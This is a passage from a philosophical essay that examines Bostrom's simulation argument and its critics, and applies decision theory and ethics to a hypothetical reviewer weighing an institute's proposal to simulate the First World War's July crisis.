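*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) also reports a mistake in the formula, which assumes that civilizations that run simulations have had as many people as those that do not. Suppose only two civilizations exist. One dies out after 999 billion people have lived in it. The other becomes posthuman after only one billion and simulates its own history a thousand times. The formula gives a simulated share of 99.8%, but the true share is 50%, because there are a trillion simulated people and a trillion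 unsimulated people.

Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. The first assumes that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor, such as more than a million. If simulating civilizations typically have 100 billion people before they become posthuman, the others would need more than 100 million billion to break this assumption. A world of 20 billion people would take some 100 million years to produce that many, which seems ample time to die out or become posthuman. The second repair counts only people at one point in history. People could rank themselves by how close their birth was to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor. Every history that gets that far contains exactly one person with rank one billion, however long it lasts, so if most histories are simulated, most people with that rank are too. *Correcting Errors* argues that both repairs contain errors and that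 the corrected versions prove less.

Chalmers raises further objections in his *Online Appendices for Reality+*. He points out that people in the distant past did not have experiences much like ours, that posthumans might re-create history with living bodies on other planets or build robots whose experiences resemble ours, and that many simulations would cover less than a whole history. The last point matters less than it seems, because many small simulations can together contain a lot of people. The institute's thousand runs would start with 450 billion people in total, more than four times as many as have ever been born.

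He also thinks that Bostrom's list of alternatives is too short. Simulators might run many ancestor simulations while taking care that nobody in them is conscious, as the institute would if it could make convincing shadow people. Moral scruples could then keep the simulated share low without anyone giving up the study of history. Or we might be the only civilization in the galaxy. Then only one civilization would have to abstain, so nothing would have to make all civilizations act alike.

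### From a share to a probability

Bostrom holds that if we learned that 99% of people with experiences like ours are simulated, each of us should be 99% confident of being simulated, unless we had information suggesting which group we belong to. He calls this a "bland indifference principle" and illustrates it with a DNA sequence that has no effects. If 60% of people carry the sequence and you have never been tested, you should put your own chance of carrying it at 60%, even though the carriers differ from one another and from you.

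Bostrom adds an argument from betting. If everyone bet that they were simulated, 99% of them would win. He gives the same answer to people who suggest that we might come early, before anyone has made the simulations. We might, but he points out that nobody inside a simulation can tell which generation they belong to, so if everybody guessed that they came early, almost everybody would be wrong.

*Philosophy in the Newspapers*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, objects that we always know something about which person we are. Someone who feels warm, for example, is not one of the people who now feel cold. According to the post, it is more plausible to consider ourselves equally likely to be any of a group of people only if we couldn't tell their experiences apart from our own, and nothing guarantees that most of those people are simulated. This objection does not defeat Bostrom's principle,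 because feeling warm is not evidence about whether we are simulated unless simulated people tend to be colder.

The philosopher Adam Elga offers a harder case. Dr Evil is about to press a button that will destroy the Earth when its defenders create ten exact duplicates of him and tell him that any duplicate who presses the button will be tortured. Under the indifference principle, he should think he is ten times as likely to be a duplicate as the original, and so he should surrender. Chalmers reports that many philosophers think the original has reason to believe that he is the original. Chalmers himself needs only a weaker principle, that we should be indifferent unless there is some special reason to favour one group.

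### Whether our suffering is evidence

Pain might be evidence about whether we are simulated. Suppose 60% of people carry a certain DNA sequence, and carriers tend to have freckles. You could then look in a mirror and get a better estimate of your own chance of carrying it than 60%. Bostrom and Kulczycki accept that specific knowledge about our own history could defeat the simulation argument in this way. In their example, simulators always end a run within a few years of its first one-megahertz processor, so anyone alive decades after that invention could conclude that they were probably not simulated.

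Suppose that 99% of people are simulated, but only 1% of simulated people live in histories as painful as ours, because most simulators have scruples. Suppose also that all unsimulated people live in such histories. Then out of 10,000 people, 99 of the 9,900 simulated people and all 100 unsimulated people have a history like ours. Someone who knows about the Somme and the influenza of 1918 is therefore one of these 199 people, and the odds that they are simulated are about even, rather than 99 to 1.

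The same discount has much less effect where simulations are more common. In the top row of the table, two trillion simulations apiece would produce 200 million simulated people for each unsimulated one. A hundredfold discount would still leave odds of two million to one that we are simulated. Our suffering would make the odds even only if about one in 200 million simulated people lived through a painful history.

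Whether the discount should be a hundred, two, or nothing depends on what simulators want. In *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument*, which Schwitzgebel (2011) published on his blog, Bostrom says that anyone who wants to go beyond his three alternatives has to think about these motives, with diffidence but without complete despair.

Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, think that posthumans would rarely choose lives like ours. People who play games prefer to be wizards and heroes, while many real lives contain illness, bereavement, prison or tedium. A civilization that survived long enough to become posthuman has probably also improved morally. But they are discussing people who enter a simulation themselves and so have good reason to be selective, whereas a historian who creates other people to do the suffering does not have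 to enjoy the result.

A faithful re-creation is exactly as painful as the original. If most simulated people live in accurate copies of real histories, pain is no evidence of whether we are simulated. The figure of 1% therefore holds only if nearly all simulated people live in softened or invented worlds.

The other reply is that careless simulators may run most of the simulations. *Does the simulation argument even need simulations?*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that even if ethical concerns led most civilizations to run only a few simulations, civilizations without such concerns could run enormous numbers. Suppose that 99 scrupulous civilizations run a thousand painless simulations each, while one callous civilization runs a million painful ones. The callous 1% of civilizations then runs about 91% of the simulations, and the odds fall only from 99 to 1 to about 90 to 1. Dainton's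 flawed programmers would be simulators of this kind.

The reply works only if scruples make people run fewer simulations. A civilization that wanted as many happy lives as possible might run more than any other. If each of the 99 also ran a million simulations, painful ones would again make up 1% of the total. Nobody has evidence about which case is more realistic, so a reviewer can reasonably say that suffering lowers the probability somewhat, but can't say by how much.

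Suffering is much stronger evidence against a scrupulous simulator for the person who suffers than for someone who reads about it. A comfortable person who reads about a famine has seen only reports, which such a simulator could produce without giving the starving people full minds. Bostrom suggests that simulators who gave full minds to only a few people would probably choose important ones, so someone as prominent as Elon Musk has an extra reason to suspect a simulation. The institute's cheaper design, for example, gives full minds to 300 statesmen and their households. On this reasoning, the Kaiser should have been more suspicious than a private, both because he was famous and because he was not suffering in the trenches.

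### Using evidence from a world that may be simulated

Bostrom relies on physics to estimate how much posthuman computers could do, yet he says that we cannot tell whether our own bodies are simulated. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, finds this combination very odd. If I have no good evidence that I have two real hands, it is hard to see how I could have good evidence about the limits of computation, since I learned about those limits from books I held in those hands.

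Bostrom answers by considering two cases. If we are not simulated, our evidence about computers is what it seems to be, and the original argument holds. If we are simulated, the world outside our simulation permits simulations and contains at least one.

Birch does not think that this is enough. One simulation would not show that there are a great many, and the real world might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate a single person. The powerful computers around us would not prove otherwise, because simulators could make one observer believe in them without building any. Simulators might also enjoy giving their creations laws of physics that make computing easier than it is in their own world.

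Birch therefore changes the DNA example. You hear that 60% of people carry the sequence, but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. He argues that you then have no reason to put your own chance of being a carrier at 60% or more. This seems wrong, at least if you have no other evidence about yourself. If the figure is correct, your chance is 60%. If it is false, you must be a carrier, since non-carriers hear the truth. Your overall chance is therefore at least 60%. Chalmers argues in the same way that if our evidence about computers is badly misleading, the most likely explanation is that we are in a simulation.

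Birch's position is stronger where we do have other evidence about ourselves. Some philosophers count the external world as part of a person's evidence, so they think someone who sees a real desk has evidence that a simulated person lacks, even though everything looks the same to both. In reply, Chalmers imagines that nine out of ten zoo zebras are holograms. A visitor looking at a real zebra should still be 90% confident that it is a hologram. Most people will agree about the zebra, and it is hard to see why a desk should be different once we know that most people with our experiences are simulated.

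In *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, Crawford (2013) argues that evidence that simulated people exist is no reason to think that I am one of them. Crawford also constructs a parallel argument that I am a "freak observer", a mind that formed by chance in a random fluctuation of matter. Anyone who rejects that conclusion should be suspicious of the same reasoning when it is used to argue that I am simulated.

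Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, starts from what I should expect if I am *not* simulated, since my evidence about computers would then be reliable. This way, he doesn't need to know how many simulated people there are. Suppose that, if I am unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like me and a 10% chance that there are a hundred simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 0.1 × 100, or 10. To turn this into a probability, we can assign nine points to my being unsimulated in a world without simulations, and one point to my being unsimulated in a world with them. In a world with simulations, I am a hundred times as likely to be simulated as not, so being simulated gets a hundred points. That is 100 of the 110 points, or a probability of about 91%.

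In Thomas's argument, someone who begins by thinking that our descendants will probably never run ancestor simulations ends up almost sure of being in one, even if a ban has a 90% chance of holding everywhere. Bostrom's reasoning leads to a weaker conclusion because he starts from the overall probability that most people are simulated. If that were 10%, the chance of being simulated would be about 10% too. Thomas treats the 10% as the probability that an unsimulated person should give to most people being simulated, and then counts the large number of simulated people in favour of the possibility that includes them.

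Thomas's conclusion depends on whom we count as being in our position. He suggests people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. A narrower description uses more of our evidence, but it may also lower the expected ratio. He gives the size of the universe as an example. If we really know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless, we know something that would be false in most simulations, where the stars would be mere appearances. He replies tentatively that we may know only that the universe *appears* vast.

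Pain is harder to dismiss in this way, since a person in pain is not just observing an appearance. If only one in a hundred simulated people lived in a history as painful as ours, there would be one simulated person in our position for each unsimulated person. The expected ratio would fall from 10 to 0.1, and the probability that we are simulated would fall from 91% to about 9%.

Thomas says that similar reasoning would support the argument about freak observers, but he leaves that question aside.

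### Consciousness, self-preservation and physics

All of this assumes that simulated people have experiences. Summers and Arvan doubt this, drawing on two theories. According to panpsychism, consciousness or something close to it is a basic feature of matter. According to panqualityism, qualities such as redness are basic features of matter. They add that brains seem to work partly by continuously varying quantities, as a mercury thermometer does, while a digital computer only represents such quantities with numbers. If consciousness depends on the physical quantities themselves, a digital soldier feels nothing. Only real brains connected to a simulation could then live in it, and Summers and Arvan see little reason for posthumans to keep large numbers of brains in vats.

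They do not claim that either theory is true, and they concede that their argument might fail if physicists discovered that our own world is digital. Their doubt that a program can feel pain, if taken seriously, makes it less likely both that the institute's soldiers would suffer and that we are simulated. A reviewer therefore cannot consistently use this doubt to approve the project while remaining confident that we live in a simulation.

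Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, accepts that simulated people can be conscious but argues that posthumans would abstain from running ancestor simulations out of fear for themselves. Simulated civilizations could run their own simulations, whose inhabitants could run more, and the outermost world would have to supply the computing power for every layer. Eventually the demand would exceed the supply, or someone further out would shut simulations down to prevent that. No civilization could be certain that it was in the outermost world, so each would have a selfish reason not to start. Harris thinks this makes widespread abstention highly probable, whether or not posthumans care about the people they would create.

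Harris acknowledges that people often ignore threats to their survival, but he blames this mainly on ignorance and the difficulty of acting together. A country gains little by cutting its emissions alone, whereas a civilization immediately avoids a danger of its own making by declining to run simulations.

This is a sensible motive, but the table shows that it would have to be almost universal. If one posthuman civilization in a thousand was reckless, or just confident that it was not simulated, 99% of people could still be simulated. Bostrom also suggests that simulators could handle the problem of layers more gently, by limiting how much computing power simulated civilizations can use. Most of those civilizations would then never run simulations, but they would contain just as many people.

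Other critics argue that the computing is impossible. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculates the energy needed to simulate the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and a low-resolution Earth that still agrees with observations of high-energy neutrinos. In every case, the energy needed is either incompatible with physics or astronomically large. He concludes that no universe with the same properties as ours could simulate ours, however advanced its technology.

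Bostrom replies that critics like Vazza overlook the shortcuts that simulators could take. Simulators would have to show physicists convincing neutrino readings, but would not have to compute the neutrinos. Edge and Brown (2026) answered Vazza in the same journal. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, which announces their response, calls Vazza's paper technically impressive but says that it misses Bostrom's basic premise.

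In 2017, Ringel and Kovrizhin showed that a standard method for simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers becomes too inefficient to be practical for certain systems. Some newspapers reported this as proof that we do not live in a simulation. Bostrom responds that simulators could use quantum computers or fake the measurements.

Physical detail might not be easy to fake. Chalmers points out that a hurricane leaves traces on everything around it, and that scientists could in principle detect a simplified model by analysing these traces. Such shortcuts are least likely to be noticed where simulators control who observes what and when. So Vazza's calculation rules out a universe like ours running a simulation that actually computes our physics, but not one that fakes what observers see. His conclusion also allows for simulators whose universe has very different physics, though we could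 then say almost nothing about their abilities or motives.

### Published estimates

In 2003 Bostrom recommended dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among his three alternatives, which would make the chance that we are simulated about a third. He now declines to give a figure, but Harris cites an estimate of about 20% from 2005. Chalmers suggested about 25% in 2022. Thomas gives no percentage, but argues that we are much more likely to be simulated than not if the expected ratio is as high as he believes.

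Schwitzgebel is far more doubtful. In *1% Skepticism* (2014), he defends assigning a combined probability of about 1% to all radically sceptical possibilities, including that we are dreaming or simulated.

The differences come mostly from judgement. No one has measured f_P, f_I or N_I, and a small change in the estimated probability that posthumans would abstain can matter more than any of the technical disputes. A reviewer who adjusts one of these figures for the evidence from suffering may count that evidence twice. For example, dividing the odds implied by Bostrom's 20% by a hundred would give a probability of about 0.25%, but Bostrom knew about the wars and epidemics of our history when he made his estimate and may already have allowed for them.

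## How the simulation argument bears on the decision to run one

Approving the institute's project could change estimates of whether we are simulated. Bostrom argues that if we go on to create ancestor simulations, we will have strong evidence that civilizations like ours survive long enough to run them and choose to do so. That would leave only the third of his alternatives, so we would have to conclude that we are simulated and suspect that our simulators are too.

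### What a successful run would show

Thomas disputes this, citing a point the philosopher Lewis made in 2013, that most simulations probably contain no simulations of their own. Suppose that people in the outermost world create 100 simulated worlds, that each of these creates 100 more, and that the process stops there. If all the worlds have equal populations, the odds that a randomly chosen person is simulated are 10,100 to 1. But 99% of the simulated worlds run no simulations. Someone who learns that their own world does run them must live in the outermost world or one of the first hundred, so the odds fall to 100 to 1.

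In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris gives another reason why successfully running a simulation might be evidence that we are not in one. Unlike an attempt in the outermost world, an attempt made inside a simulation can fail because the computers further out are not powerful enough.

A successful run would show that ancestor simulations are possible, which supports Bostrom, but it would also show that our world runs them, which few simulated worlds may do. The net effect on the probability that we are simulated depends on how often simulated civilizations get this far compared with unsimulated ones. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% chance that we are simulated. Success raises that to 43% if simulated civilizations are three times as likely as unsimulated ones to complete such a project, and lowers it to 8% if they are a third as likely. Nobody knows which is closer to the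 truth, so the evidence is much less secure than Bostrom's phrase "strong evidence" suggests.

### Evidence and causes

Even if Bostrom is right, approving the project would not put the reviewer in a simulation. Any simulators would have started the reviewer's world long before the application arrived. The reviewer is like a Calvinist who believes that God decided before his birth whether to save him, and that a pious life is a sign of having been chosen. If the Calvinist gives up drinking to feel surer of heaven, he gains more evidence that he was chosen but doesn't affect God's decision.

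Under causal decision theory, people should judge an act by what it would cause, so the Calvinist should carry on drinking if he enjoys it and has no other reason to stop. Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the act they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen, so he should stop. A reviewer who dreads being simulated has a similar reason to refuse the application, but only under evidential decision theory and only if approval would really be bad news.

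Greene (2020), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, describes a case in which it would be. Margaret, a computer scientist, has written a program that will simulate millions of variations of her past life. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. The others live out a natural lifespan. Margaret would love to see the results, but she might be one of the simulated Margarets. Greene assigns these values to the outcomes:

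| | Margaret is unsimulated | Margaret is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| She runs the program | 1 | −1 |
| She does not | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the program creates a million simulated Margarets who all reason as the original does. If Margaret runs it, so do the million others, and only the original is unsimulated. The expected value of running it is then almost −1, so under evidential decision theory she should not run it.

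On the causal theory, Margaret uses her current estimate of the chance that she is simulated. If it is 30%, running the program is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so she should run it. But once she expects to run it, she should become more confident that she is simulated, which lowers the value of running it. If she then decides against it, her confidence falls and running it looks worthwhile again. Some causal decision theorists accept that she has no stable answer. Greene sides with those who find running it plainly irrational, and thinks Margaret had strong reason not to write the program at all. If she expects to refrain for reasons that an unsimulated Margaret would share, she can also infer that she is unsimulated.

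Greene suggests that, like Margaret, we should believe that we are unsimulated and refrain from running ancestor simulations. But Margaret learns about her simulator from her own choice because her simulator is another Margaret. The reviewer's simulators might have different laws, or no review boards, so a refusal would be weak evidence about what they did. The institute's project also wouldn't create anyone in the reviewer's position, since nobody in 1914 Europe had to decide whether to run an ancestor simulation. The purely evidential reason to refuse is therefore slight.

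### Creating an afterlife to make one likelier

Evidential reasoning can also favour running simulations. Some people on internet forums propose creating worlds like ours whose inhabitants, when they die, move to a long and pleasant second life with everyone they have lost. If most people with lives like ours are in such worlds, we probably are too. Working to create them should therefore make us more confident of an afterlife for ourselves, and even for relatives who have already died. The new people only have to be unable to tell their situation from ours, so this plan, unlike a resurrection simulation, does not require copying anyone in particular.

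A causal decision theorist would reply that donating to the project cannot change whether a dead mother has woken up in a second life. Another objection is that if such worlds were common, most of the years lived in them would belong to the second life. If seventy ordinary years were followed by three thousand pleasant ones, only about 2% of the years would belong to the first life, so finding ourselves in an ordinary life would be evidence against such worlds being common. This objection fails if we count people instead of years, because everyone in these worlds lives the first life once.

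The moral objection is more serious. The evidence works only if the simulated people's first lives are as painful as ours, since otherwise we could tell our lives from theirs. A donor would be paying for other people to suffer so that he could feel more hopeful about his own death. The idea gives a believer in evidential decision theory a small extra reason to want permanent homes for the people in the July 1914 runs, because a world that cares for its simulated people is slightly better evidence of kind simulators than one that deletes them. But this reason applies only once the institute has decided to create those people, so it does not justify creating them.

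### Reward and punishment by simulators

Bostrom suggests a selfish motive for kindness. If nobody can be sure of living in the outermost world, everyone has to consider that simulators might reward or punish them, perhaps based on moral standards, and an afterlife becomes a real possibility. Even the outermost civilization would have this reason to behave well. Since simulators would then be more likely to care about morality, the people they simulate would have more reason to behave well too. Bostrom thinks this "truly virtuous circle" might produce a universal ethical imperative that everyone has an interest in obeying.

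The selfish motive for restraint depends on a simulator who watches, is willing to intervene and objects to cruelty. But whoever simulated the reviewer's world created one in which millions of people died in the First World War, and so seems unlikely to punish the institute for doing the same. The simulator might be a historian who admires the project, or might be bored and prefer eventful worlds. The same circular reasoning could support other standards. If everyone expected simulators to reward accurate history, everyone would have a selfish reason to re-create the Somme as faithfully as possible.

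Punishing cruelty still seems a more likely policy than punishing restraint. Suppose the reviewer gives a 20% chance of being simulated and, if so, a 2% chance that the simulators would punish approval and a 1% chance that they would punish refusal. Approval then carries a risk of punishment 0.2 percentage points higher than refusal does. These figures are invented, and swapping the last two would reverse the conclusion. Saad mentions that creating many simulated people with malevolent impulses, and punishing those who act on them, could strengthen the incentive. Powerful people who felt tempted to do harm would then have reason to suspect that they were in such a simulation. But this method would create more people who suffer.

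### Whether approval could end the reviewer's world

If simulators would shut down a world because its inhabitants ran simulations, approving the application would cause the shutdown, and both decision theories would count that harm against approval. Jenkins instead predicts that simulators end a world once its people can widely build simulations of their own, and calls planning beyond that date "futile". On that prediction, refusing the application would not prevent a shutdown, because the reviewer's world already has the technology. If the technology is already widespread and the world has not ended, the reviewer has some evidence that nobody is following the policy Jenkins describes.

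Harris's worry about layers of simulation draws on Greene, who points out that programmers today usually terminate runaway programs. Simulators could instead alter the simulated world so that its computers failed or its people lost interest in simulations. But this might ruin the simulation for research into what would have happened under different conditions. Greene's example of such research is the cause of the First World War.

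Greene considers the objection that all advanced technology uses computing power, and replies that only nested simulations make the demand grow without limit. The institute's original proposal would avoid unlimited nesting because each run would end in 1920, long before anyone inside could build a suitable computer. The proposal would still need a lot of computing power. If a brain simulated inside a simulation takes no more computing than any other simulated brain, the thousand runs would require as much as simulating ten billion of the reviewer's contemporaries for 315 years. The July crisis project, with ten runs of 3,300 people for 37 days, would require as much as simulating those ten billion for about ten seconds. Its permanent homes would then add one person for every 300,000 already being simulated.

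Simulators could also handle the larger project by running the reviewer's whole world more slowly, which nobody inside would notice. But Greene argues that scientists should not run an experiment that might destroy us unless the chance is extremely small. Greene suggests that if physicists had found even a 0.001% chance of disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, only extreme rewards could have justified continuing. In a world of ten billion people, that chance means 100,000 expected deaths. A reviewer who thinks there is a 20% chance of being in a simulation would reach the same figure if the chance that simulators would end the world in response to the project were 1 in 20,000.

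It is hard to be confident that the chance is lower than that, but refusing carries risks of the same kind. Saad lists several things that might lead simulators to shut us down, including heavy use of computing power, a dangerous superintelligence, the discovery that we are simulated, and a loss of research or entertainment value. The last means that simulators might end a world because it stopped being interesting. The thousand runs would need a lot of computing power, which is a specific reason to think that approving them is riskier than refusing, but the July crisis project would need too little for this to matter.

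Saad also suggests that simulators might end a world for moral reasons, such as too much suffering. The reviewer's world has already survived one First World War, so any such threshold must be higher than that, but a thousand more such wars might exceed it. However, a simulator who cared about the victims could stop the institute's computer and move them somewhere better instead of ending the reviewer's world, which would kill ten billion people, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

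Someone might even approve the project in the hope of causing a moral shutdown. Saad points out that if our future will contain more suffering than anything could make up for, getting our world shut down might be a long-shot escape, though he warns that taking it too soon could be a catastrophic moral error. If our world is not simulated, re-creating the war for this purpose would add a thousand wars' worth of suffering without ending any.

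### Finding out that the world is simulated

Greene also warns against experiments to test whether we are simulated, comparing them to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. Beane and other physicists have proposed looking for signs of a simulation in high-energy cosmic rays. We would learn little from finding nothing, because a good simulation could hide the signs, but finding them might change history so much that simulators studying the past would have no reason to keep our world running.

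Saad cites Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2022) for reasons to think such a discovery would not be dangerous. One is that simulators may suspect that they are simulated themselves, and would then be very interested in how a society reacts to finding out. Another is that most of life would probably go on as before. People would still have wars and a changing climate to deal with, and many already believe that someone created their world. People in an unsimulated world could also mistakenly conclude that they are simulated, so historians there might want to know the effects. Caution does not clearly favour avoiding the experiments either, because simulators who were waiting for the discovery might end a world that seemed unlikely to reach it.

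These replies show that the danger is speculative in both directions. They also weaken the institute's excuse for deceiving its simulated Europeans, since learning the truth might hardly change how people live. The institute could still argue that the truth would distract statesmen during the July crisis.

### Present suffering and the far future

The institute could try to justify its project by arguing that its findings might help prevent human extinction, protecting so many future lives that the suffering in its simulations would look small by comparison. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, argues that the chance of being simulated weakens this kind of reasoning. Long simulations take more computing than short ones, so most simulated copies of us probably live in worlds that end fairly soon. When we help people now, our copies help people in all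 those worlds, but efforts to improve the far future succeed only in worlds that last long enough to have one.

Suppose that an unsimulated civilization at our stage will have 10^12 years of human life in the next century and 10^20 years in the far future, and that one millionth of that future life, or 10^14 years, belongs to simulated people who think they are living in our century. Among people who think they live in our century, simulated years of life then outnumber unsimulated ones by 100 to 1, so the chance that we have the long future ahead of us is 1 in 101. This reduces the expected size of our future from 10^20 years to about 10^18.

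If the unsimulated civilization's future were ten times as long, and the same share of it went to simulations of our century, the chance that we were unsimulated would fall to 1 in 1,001, and our expected future would still be about 10^18 years of life. Under these assumptions, imagining a bigger future doesn't make the far future more important. But 10^18 years is a million times the life in the next century. The difficulty of influencing distant events reduces this advantage further, though by Tomasik's rough calculation the far future remains several orders of magnitude more important.

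Saad adds that even a small constant risk of shutdown makes distant outcomes count for less. If simulators had a 0.1% chance of ending our world each year, our world would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 0.005% chance of lasting ten thousand. This risk exists only if we are simulated, so a reviewer who gives a 20% chance that we are would reduce the expected value of the distant future by at most a fifth.

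Tomasik's argument also depends on how we count copies. If two identical experiences count as one, as Unification implies, then helping people in a hundred identical worlds does no more good than helping them in one, and the far future regains much of its importance. The people the institute proposes to simulate would suffer during the runs whether or not the reviewer's world had a long future, so the argument gives their suffering somewhat more weight against any distant benefit. It does not defeat the case for a project that would prevent extinction, but the institute has not shown that its own project would.
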